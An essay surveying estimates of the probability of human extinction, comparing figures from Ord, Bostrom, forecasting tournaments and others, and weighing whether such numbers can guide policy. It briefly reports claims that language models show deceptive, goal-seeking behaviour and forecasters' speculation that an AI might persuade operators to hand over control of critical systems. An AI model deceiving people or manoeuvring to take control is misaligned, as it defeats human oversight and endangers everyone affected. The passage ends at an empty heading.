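# Estimating the Probability of Human Extinction, and Whether the Estimates Can Guide Decisions

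## What the estimates say and how far apart they are

Human extinction means the death of every human being, with no successors. Since the 1990s, philosophers, astronomers, economists and forecasters have estimated its probability, usually over the next hundred years or before 2100. Two well-known estimates come from Oxford. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports that the median estimate among participants at a conference was a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, a wider category that includes extinction, at about one in six over the next hundred years. Other estimates are as low as 1%. For single hazards, such as an engineered pandemic, published estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

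Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 such claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They expect researchers to keep making them because people want numbers for setting priorities and making policy. Some of the variation among these numbers reflects disagreement about the world, but a good deal of it arises because the estimators were considering different events over different periods.

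### Which event

The usual starting point is the definition in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which calls a risk existential if its bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An existential catastrophe is the outcome itself, either extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A permanent collapse of civilisation would qualify even if a few million people lived on. The probability of existential catastrophe is therefore at least as high as the probability of extinction, and may be much higher.

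The end of Earth-originating intelligent life is also slightly different from human extinction. If a machine intelligence killed everyone and carried on with its own projects, intelligent life that began on Earth would still exist. Bostrom blurs this distinction by listing a badly programmed superintelligence among the disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life dies out, although the superintelligence would presumably survive.

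Global catastrophes rank below these. They are disasters of some stated worldwide scale that need not end in extinction. Writers set the scale very differently. A 2025 review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, *Extinction of the human species*, cites one threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage and another of the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, which today would be about 80 times as many deaths.

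Estimates depend heavily on which event is being estimated. In the Oxford survey, Sandberg and Bostrom asked about three levels of severity. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that a single natural pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100, a 5% chance that one would kill at least a billion, and a 0.05% chance that one would cause human extinction. The first estimate is 1,200 times the last, even though the same people answered both questions on the same occasion.

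Even careful readers confuse these events. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were no better than fifty-fifty that our present civilisation would survive to the end of the century. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, a report from the 2008 conference, keeps that wording, but Beard and colleagues list Rees among those who estimated the overall probability of human extinction. Similarly, Fergus Simpson put "global catastrophic risk" at 0.2% a year in 2016, but Beard and colleagues cite him for a 20% probability that we will not survive the next century. Michael Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, flagged this second discrepancy.

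### Frequency and credence

A probability can be a frequency, which is the share of past cases in which something happened, used as a guide to the next case. It can also be a credence, which is a person's degree of belief that something will happen, revised as evidence comes in. Insurers can work with frequencies because houses burn down every day. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

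People can count events related to extinction, such as impacts from space. Bostrom cites a rate of about one collision every half a million years with a body at least a kilometre wide. To estimate the probability of extinction from that rate, someone has to judge how likely such an impact would be to kill everybody, and no record settles that. The final number therefore draws on frequencies but is mainly a credence. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on subjective opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

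Bostrom openly defines the probability of a risk as the best current subjective estimate. His example is the first atomic bomb test, which some of the physicists worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people who did not yet know this had reason to give ignition some probability, and they had to decide based on what they knew.

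Credences are not therefore arbitrary. Beard and colleagues point out that a person who states one owes others the reasons for it, so that they can challenge or update it. The rule for updating is Bayes' theorem, which in its simplest form reads:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose one person thinks the chance of human extinction this century is 10% and another thinks it is 0.1%. Both then learn something that is twice as likely to be true if extinction is coming than if it isn't. The first person's estimate rises to about 18% and the second's to about 0.2%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about ninety. With a great deal of evidence, their starting points would no longer matter much, but evidence about extinction is scarce. This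 is one reason to expect honest and competent people to publish very different figures.

### Over how long

A probability of extinction means little without a period. If the risk is the same every year, and we call it r, then humanity survives T years only by getting through each of them in turn, and the chance of that is

(1 − r)^T

A risk of R per century converts to a yearly risk of r = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/100). Ord's estimate of one in six per century is about 0.18% a year. At that rate, humanity would have a (5/6)^10, or about 16%, chance of surviving ten centuries and an even chance of surviving 380 years.

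Assuming a constant rate makes the estimates easier to compare, but few of the people who made them believe the rate is constant. *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000 years. Had the risk been 0.18% a year throughout, the chance of surviving this long would have been less than one in 10^158, so anyone who accepts Ord's figure has to think that the danger is new. Ord also expects the danger to pass. Aird's database records Ord's view that humanity has about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential. If the risk over the next hundred years is one in six, an overall chance of one half leaves a risk of at most 40% for all later centuries combined.

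The period an estimate covers can make a mild estimate look alarming, or an alarming one look mild. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the chance that humanity would avoid extinction for the next five centuries at perhaps as high as 70%. A 30% risk sounds worse than Ord's 17%, but spread evenly it is about 7% a century. Bostrom's 2002 estimate is harder to compare. He wrote that a probability below 25% for existential disaster would be "misguided", but the sentence gives no period. A 25% risk works out to 0.29% a year over one century, or 0.003% a year over a hundred centuries. He goes on to discuss the greatest risks on a time-scale of "a couple of centuries or less", which suggests, but does not confirm, that he had a period nearer one century in mind.

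An estimate also depends on how hard it assumes people will work to reduce the risks. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", with people working about as hard as they did when the estimator wrote. According to *xrisk questions*, a later copy of Aird's database, Ord's one in six already allows for people taking the risks more seriously than they do now. He gives a separate figure for a world that carries on as before.

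### The estimates side by side

The astrophysicist Richard Gott argued in 1993, from the age of the species alone, that humanity had less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year in order to decide how heavily to discount the welfare of future people. Aird leaves that number out of his database because he thinks Stern did not really mean it as an estimate. He does include the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate of a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century. He also includes the median forecast from users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, which in July 2019 was a 1% chance that no humans would be alive at the start of 2100.

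The most recent estimates from a large organised effort come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with very good track records on short-range questions. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's summary, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, gives the median probability of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among domain experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a global catastrophe, the medians were 20% among domain experts and 9% among superforecasters.

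In the table, the column "per century" spreads each figure evenly over its period and restates it for a hundred years.

| Who and when | Event | Period | Figure as stated | Per century | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott, 1993 | Human extinction | 5,100 years | under 2.5% | under 0.05% | Statistical argument from the age of the species |
| Leslie, 1996 | Human extinction | 500 years | 30% or more | 7% or more | Judgement, starting from a statistical argument |
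| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | none given | 25% or more | unknown | Individual judgement |
| Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | to 2100 | 50% or more | 51% or more | Individual judgement |
| Stern Review, 2006 | Human extinction | one year | 0.1% | 9.5% | Assumption for a discount rate |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 19% | 20% | Median of an informal survey |
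| Metaculus, 2019 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 1% | 1.2% | Median of website users |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | to 2100 | 1% | 1.2% | Individual judgement |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1 in 6 | 17% | Individual judgement, by hazard |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 6% | 7.6% | Median after group discussion |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | to 2100 | 1% | 1.3% | Median after group discussion |

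The estimates from the Oxford survey, Metaculus and the two XPT medians are directly comparable because they concern the same event before nearly the same date. They range from 1% to 19%. Ord and MacAskill also estimate the same event as each other, over nearly the same period, but their figures differ by a factor of more than ten. Leslie's and Gott's estimates can be compared with the extinction figures only if risk is assumed to be spread evenly over centuries, which is a strong assumption. Rees and Bostrom should be left out of any ranking, since Rees estimates a different event and Bostrom gives no period.

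ÓhÉigeartaigh remarks that Ord's overall figure of one in six is similar to the Oxford survey's 19%, but they agree less closely than they appear to. The survey's figure is for extinction alone, while Ord's also includes futures in which people survive, so his probability for extinction alone is at most one in six.

Averaging the estimates does not help. Aird converted eight of the overall estimates in his database to a risk per century, and their mean is 18.2%. One of the eight is Rees's figure for the end of civilisation, and without it the mean drops to 13.5%. Aird also warns that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers, so the eight estimates carry less weight than eight independent ones would. Bostrom remarks in *Existential Risk*, a later paper, that estimates of 10–20% for this century are fairly typical among those who have examined the issue. The same caution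 applies here, because the people who examine the issue were mostly worried about it already.

Estimates differ much more for particular hazards than for overall risk. Ord puts existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century. James Fodor, replying to Ord in 2020, gave 0.0002% for extinction from the same cause, and in 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.0001% for synthetic biology. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure is some 33,000 times lower than Ord's, even though they were estimating a similar event, the end of all human life or a collapse without recovery, so definitions cannot explain the gap. For artificial intelligence, Aird lists figures from 0.05% (Fodor, for one pathway only) to 50% (Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher). Fodor said that nobody should take his numbers very seriously, and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed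 with Ord.

More recent work has not narrowed the range. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review gives no overall probability of its own and relies on Ord and the 2008 survey. He judges extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely and finds it unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage would cause extinction. He also reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing extinction or something equally bad. Because these percentages are shares of respondents, they should not be entered in the table as probabilities of extinction.

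Researchers disagree about whether these estimates are useful. Some, including Ord, think a rough number is better than none, because anyone who sets priorities among these dangers already relies on one, even if they don't state it. Others think the numbers are too unreliable to guide public policy, and that publishing them makes guesses look more authoritative than they are. Beard and colleagues think the problem is largely the methods used to produce the estimates, and that better methods, applied openly, would make the estimates usable.

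## The case for putting a number on extinction

Ord and Bostrom offer their probabilities of extinction as best guesses, and hardly anyone who publishes such a number claims to have measured it. Governments and donors will decide how much to spend on extinction risks with or without a figure, and people who favour figures think rough ones lead to fewer mistakes than unstated hunches.

### Unstated estimates

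Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who think about complicated policies already make forecasts and rely on them, usually without noticing. In congressional hearings on AI, speakers assume that the risk is above zero and large enough to matter, but they rarely state the probability they start from. *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about people who object to numbers on principle.

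The argument is sound, but it doesn't give us a probability. Suppose a foundation pays for work on pandemics and not for work on asteroids. It may think pandemics are more likely or cheaper to prevent, or that someone else is already dealing with asteroids. Its choice is consistent with a very wide range of probabilities. One commenter on the essay objected to being offered only two options, precise estimates or gut feeling. Another preferred estimates from randomised trials to numbers that people had essentially made up. A defender of the essay agreed that weakly supported numbers deserve less trust, but said that trusting them less was more reasonable than refusing to use numbers at all.

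The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) that even an invented number is usually better than none. He describes a student who would not estimate the chance of a computer breaking down in a given month, because any figure would be made up. Alexander answers that a guess of 5% still reflects the student's knowledge that computers seldom break in any given month. If the true figure is 20%, the guess is wrong by a factor of four but still better than a number drawn at random.

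His medical example is a harder test of invented numbers, because doctors have trained intuition to use instead. A woman has a positive mammogram, and her doctor must judge how likely she is to have breast cancer. In the usual version of this textbook problem, 1% of the women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. The correct answer is 7.8%, but most doctors say something like 80%. A doctor who had forgotten the 1% and guessed 3% would still get about 20% from Bayes' theorem, which is much closer to the correct answer than 80% is.

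This doctor guesses one number and takes the other two from clinical data. Nobody has such data for extinction by AI, so every number in the calculation would be a guess. Alexander also requires that the doctor's guess be off by less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for engineered pandemics don't meet that condition. Two estimates of the same event differ by a factor of 33,000, so at least one must be off by a factor of at least 180.

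Alexander himself worries about what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous reward can dominate the calculation and lead someone to give everything they own to a cult. He therefore recommends using invented numbers as a second opinion alongside intuition.

### Words and numbers

People who avoid numbers generally use phrases like "highly unlikely" instead. Ord complains in *The Precipice* that some readers take this phrase to mean one in four and others one in 50. The meaning also shifts with the stakes, because "highly unlikely" often suggests that a danger is small enough to ignore, and a one in 50 chance of human extinction is too large to ignore.

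Alexander returned to the subject in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He imagines a team of experts who report that a landing on Mars before 2050 is "very unlikely". A space agency might act differently if they mean 5% than if they mean 25%, so it would have to ask which. The same phrase also describes the chance that people will reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, though the three probabilities are plainly different. The problem is worse for extinction, because Ord's estimates for single hazards range from one in ten to one in a billion, and no familiar set of English phrases could distinguish probabilities across eight orders of magnitude.

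One objection is that a number looks more precise than the knowledge behind it. Alexander replies that when superforecasters say 23% rather than 20%, the extra digit carries information. Researchers could learn this only by comparing forecasts with what happened, and no such check supports a 1% estimate of extinction, even from the same forecasters.

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives another reason for using numbers. He suggests that some people prefer vague language because they don't want to be pinned down, but says he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can try to improve on his figures. Critics have done so. Fodor, for example, could say how far he disagreed with Ord about engineered pandemics only because Ord had given a figure of one in 30.

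### Events that happen once

Alexander argues that unique events can have probabilities too, which a sceptic might deny even after accepting all this for computers and mammograms. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a particular president a 17% chance of being impeached. That president will either be impeached or not, but across many questions, about 17% of the events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen. An oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks we should call a number a probability if it behaves like one in every practical respect.

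This is convincing for impeachments, where the team's record on other questions is the reason to trust the 17%. It is much less clear whether that record is any guide to the accuracy of extinction forecasts. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about Mars, but he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

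We can check whether credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and extinction by 2100 from AI an 8% chance, has made a mistake, because the second event is included in the first. Coherence is a weak test, though, because a person can fit either a 0.0001% or a 50% chance of extinction into a coherent set of beliefs.

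I think Alexander is mistaken when he claims that a person with zero knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%.

Someone equally ignorant about whether AI, pandemics or nuclear war would be the sole cause of extinction would have to give each a 50% chance, but the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to 150%. Alexander makes a stronger point when he adds that nobody is so ignorant, since everyone knows, for instance, that most technologies don't destroy the world.

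A single probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. Alexander gives a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin with an unknown bias, and says that anyone who cares about the difference can ask. The difference affects how much the estimate should change with new evidence. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to two in three for the other, assuming that every degree of bias was equally likely beforehand. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore aims to tell decision-makers how robust the evidence for each risk is, as well as how likely the risk is.

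### Numbers as a common reference

Karger argues that collecting estimates is useful even if they are all wrong, because people can then say whether they are much more or much less worried than the experts or superforecasters in the XPT, and explain why. He would like a record of how beliefs about existential risk change, similar to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has tracked expectations about inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Such a record could track opinion but not correct it, because extinction forecasts can't soon be checked against outcomes as inflation forecasts can.

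A later project on AI shows what Karger has in mind. It brought together 22 people in two groups. At the start, the concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

Yet both groups gave a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that the groups disagree largely about timing, which would have been hard to discover from an argument without numbers. However, the 1,000-year question also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as AI halving the human population, so the groups may have moved closer partly because the event was easier to bring about.

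Karger says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts properly when probabilities are low. He also says there is less evidence so far that subjective forecasts are useful to policymakers, who find it hard to rely on a number without an explanation.

### Ord's estimates

Ord puts these arguments into practice in a table in *The Precipice*. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird knew of no other single source nearly as comprehensive. The figures below are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The total for natural hazards comes from AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

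| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other hazards of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2% |
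| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen hazards of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord counts natural pandemics separately from the natural hazards, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. The "other" row includes lasting dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

The rows do combine to roughly the stated total. If the hazards are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each:

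0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

That leaves a risk of about 18%, or one in 5.6. Four rows account for nearly all of it: AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen hazards and "other". Removing the other rows would lower the total by less than a third of a percentage point, so the hazards with the best historical records, such as asteroids, have almost no effect on the famous figure. *Critical Review of The Precipice* notes that AI alone contributes about ten of the seventeen points.

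Ord asks readers to treat the estimates as showing the right order of magnitude, and says that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The total would be about 6% if all of them were three times too high, and about 47% if all were three times too low. Aird found this margin surprisingly narrow, and suspected that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might be appropriate after any amount of research. He pointed out that the true risk from AI could be thousands of times smaller than Ord's one in ten, but cannot be a hundred times larger. Aird was also unsure whether Ord's estimate for "unaligned AI" included deliberate misuse and a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, both of which Ord discusses.

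Ord's estimate of one in six allows for a stronger human response, which roughly halves the total. He compares our course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thinks we will remove one before pulling the trigger. On that picture, the risk without a stronger response would be about one in three, so quoting one in six as the risk if we do nothing understates Ord's view by half. Estimating what precautions could achieve requires both figures, and the one in six depends on a guess about politics as well as about the hazards.

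### The revision of 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed four of the risks and judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for the lower part of the range that modellers had considered. Climate scientists had also narrowed the range of warming they thought likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme cases less likely. A commenter on the forum copy replied that the same scientists now expected serious harm at lower temperatures, which might cancel the improvement.

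Ord thought nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He thought the picture was mixed for pandemics and AI. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. Language models were not inherently agents and had absorbed a great deal about human values, and governments had begun to pay attention to AI, but the largest companies in the world were now racing one another.

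Ord gave no new probabilities. He explained that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. This is reasonable for nuclear war, where doubling the estimate would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total. It's much less reasonable for AI, where doubling the estimate would raise the total from one in six to more than one in four. One of the main arguments for stating a number is that people can update it, but Ord's update consists of "up", "down" and "mixed", the sort of language he had set out to replace with numbers.

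In an undated interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, he still puts the overall risk at roughly one in six, but his view of AI seems to have shifted. According to the published summary of a podcast, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he now says reinforcement learning has led language models to show goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour, which removes one of his more reassuring points from 2024.

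### Calibration and ranking

In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023), the statistician Steven Stern asks what could make Ord's number correct. We can check a weather forecaster's one in six chance of rain by collecting all the days on which she gave that forecast and seeing whether it rained on a sixth of them. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, but nobody can run the test on extinction. Stern contrasts calibration with discrimination, which concerns only whether the forecaster ranks more likely events above less likely ones. He suggests reading Ord's table as such a ranking, with AI near the top and asteroids near the bottom.

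Stern can offer a comparison only for asteroids. Jean-Marc Salotti used the moon's impact history to estimate the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about one in 300 million. Ord's figure is 300 times higher, well outside his factor-of-three margin of error, though it also covers catastrophes that leave survivors. Salotti and Ord would both still put asteroids far below nuclear war, so the ranking could hold despite an error that large.

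Stern, however, trusts the ranking too much. Without outcomes, we can't check the order of the hazards any more than we can check the percentages, and he himself would place AI much lower than Ord does. He also describes Bayesian probabilities as a kind of ranking system, but Bayes' theorem multiplies odds, so using it requires their sizes as well as their order.

A ranking would not serve Ord's purpose even if it were right. AI would rank above nuclear war whether it were a hundred times as dangerous, as Ord believes, or only 1% more dangerous, but the two cases would justify very different budgets. Aird relied on Ord's ratios when he asked whether 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, should pay more attention to "other" and unforeseen hazards, which Ord thinks are respectively 20 and 33 times as risky as nuclear war.

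Ranking hazards separately can also hide how one makes another worse. Ord told 80,000 Hours, in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), that great-power war adds more than a percentage point to existential risk. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, but it does not appear in any row of the table.

Rankings and ratios don't show the absolute size of the risk. If we divided every number in Ord's table by a thousand, they would stay the same, but the total would fall to about one in 5,300. In a 2018 forum discussion, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, Gregory Lewis, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the absolute size matters surprisingly little. He thought that for people who care about the very long future, the case for reducing existential risk is much the same at one in ten as at one in 100,000, and that comparisons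 between hazards are more useful than the total. Another participant disagreed, arguing that at the high end, precautions would be worth taking just to save people alive today, whereas at the low end, even someone who cares mainly about the distant future might do better to work on something else.

The second view is closer to what Ord needs. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that we "can't quite calculate our chances of falling", but that humanity has never been in more danger. That comparison between periods could be true even if the danger were tiny. To show that the danger deserves to be a global priority, he has to say roughly how large it is. He thinks his estimate has room for error, because a sceptic who put the risk at one in 100 should still treat it as a priority, and would not need much evidence to move to one in ten. By Bayes' theorem, the evidence would have to be eleven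 times as probable if the catastrophe were coming as if it were not. Someone who starts at one in a million would need evidence about 110,000 times as probable to reach one in ten.

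## The case that the numbers should not guide public policy

Ord can plan his own donations around a risk of one in six without convincing anyone else, but a government that acts on the same figure spends other people's money and may restrict what they do. In their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction by AI are far too unreliable for governments to act on. They don't object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them, and they largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities. They also allow that better evidence might one day make these estimates usable for policy, though they don't expect it.

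### Past cases, theory and judgement

If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for evidence beyond the number itself. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways a forecaster can answer a sceptic: point to past cases, derive the number from a theory, or ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, which is still good enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had left the euro when people were forecasting a Greek exit in 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI,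 people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns.

A forecaster with a good enough theory can estimate a probability without past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a brain, but they also have to guess how much a brain uses. Even if both the assumption and the guess were right, we would not know whether people could control such an AI.

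Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, because scientists can estimate that risk by combining past cases with theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how much dust would darken the skies for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this approach works only because the system is purely physical.

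But the calculation ends with the collapse of agriculture, and we can't use physics to work out whether everybody would then starve. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* (2026) that we can estimate how often a dinosaur-killing asteroid arrives, but can't reliably estimate whether people would deflect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard judgement, the remaining option, as a separate kind of support, because a forecaster's hunch still needs past cases or a theory behind it. Calling it a judgement only lets the forecaster avoid showing that support. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that XPT participants gave for their AI forecasts and found speculation rather than models. Participants suggested that an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, cool the planet to help its computers run and accidentally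 kill everyone, or look for resources in space and leave us alone. With so little to go on, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one among the superforecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record is a reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain an extinction estimate. They argue that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and that, by their calculation, it could take a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who habitually overstates tiny risks.

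Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied that numbers are useful even without a reference class, because they show how differently two people expect the future to go. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand, while the worrier, who had given it an 80% chance, moves only to 10.2%.

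The sceptic's numbers cannot all be right, however. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it, is one in 100,000. That is ten times the sceptic's original figure for extinction by AI, which covered extinction with or without an attack. The slip partly supports Hickman, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily people who work with forecasts get small probabilities wrong, and correcting it would not show whether one in a million or 10% is closer to the truth.

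Hickman also thinks that speculation about larger dangers is more useful for setting priorities than a solid estimate of a very unlikely disaster. Governments can't prepare only for the hazards with the best data, since those hazards add little to Ord's total.

### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote only about AI, and some of their argument is weaker for other hazards. States have fought many wars, come close to nuclear war several times and used nuclear weapons in one conflict. This thin record is still better evidence about the chance of nuclear war than anything we have about the chance of losing control of an AI. But it includes no nuclear war that killed everyone. We can use physics to estimate how smoke would affect the climate, as we do for asteroid dust, but not to predict how many weapons leaders would fire or how survivors would feed themselves. The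 reference-class objection is therefore much stronger against Ord's estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war than against an estimate of the chance of nuclear war itself.

Engineered pandemics are closer to AI because, although past epidemics show how diseases spread, nobody designed those diseases to kill as many people as possible. Terrorist attacks might tell us something about the people who would release such a disease, but titotal shows how little even a large reference class can help. Researchers recorded over 13,000 attacks across fifty years and found a clear pattern in the death tolls. If we extend that pattern to the whole human population, the chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years is three in a billion. titotal doesn't recommend taking this estimate seriously, because the pattern would have to hold far beyond any attack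 on record.

### Justifying the costs to those who bear them

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that would apply even if the forecasts were accurate. A law binds people even if they doubt the forecast behind it. They hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that those people could reasonably reject. Officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, which they can do only if the forecaster has explained it to them. This is especially important when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open AI models, which developers release for anyone to use. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a danger they may reasonably doubt.

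The same argument applies to a ban on research into dangerous viruses. It is weaker against spending on vaccines, which costs most taxpayers a little and forbids nothing. The argument also doesn't rule out all use of numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the XPT for publishing its forecasters' reasoning, because officials can then decide whether that reasoning is good enough.

The weak point in this argument is that a government can impose risks on people as well as restrictions. If it allows a company to build a dangerous system, it exposes everyone to a risk that most of them never accepted, and it owes them an explanation of why that risk is small enough. Reasonable people can reject a one-in-a-million estimate of that risk, just as they can reject an estimate of 10%.

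### Whether the estimates lean high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are mostly too high, not just unreliable. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI might end it. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high personal estimate has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also belong to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Forecasters can't discover and correct a shared bias about extinction by checking a series of results, as election forecasters could after a few elections.

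These suspicions are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure any of the biases, and other biases would lower the estimates. People who build AI for a living have an obvious motive to think it harmless. titotal notes that some people avoid alarming information or assume that the future will be like the present, which would make their estimates too low. titotal also describes people who overestimate out of modesty. Such a person gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, because being 99% sure it won't happen feels arrogant. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000.

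Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the way forecasting websites grade forecasts. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster with a wide range of probabilities in mind should report the higher end, but the correct answer is the mean, as they say in their own footnote.

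Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The mean is about 1 in 300, far above the middle value of 1 in 10,000. By the ordinary rules of probability, the mean is the chance that person should give extinction, whether or not their forecast will be scored.

In another footnote, they acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They leave these aside because people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions, and they think that anyone who wants to restrict others' freedom has to prove the case. This is a defensible rule about when a state may act, though drug companies have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and a government could require the same of AI companies. But the rule doesn't help us estimate the size of the risk.

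### Hidden values and confusing numbers

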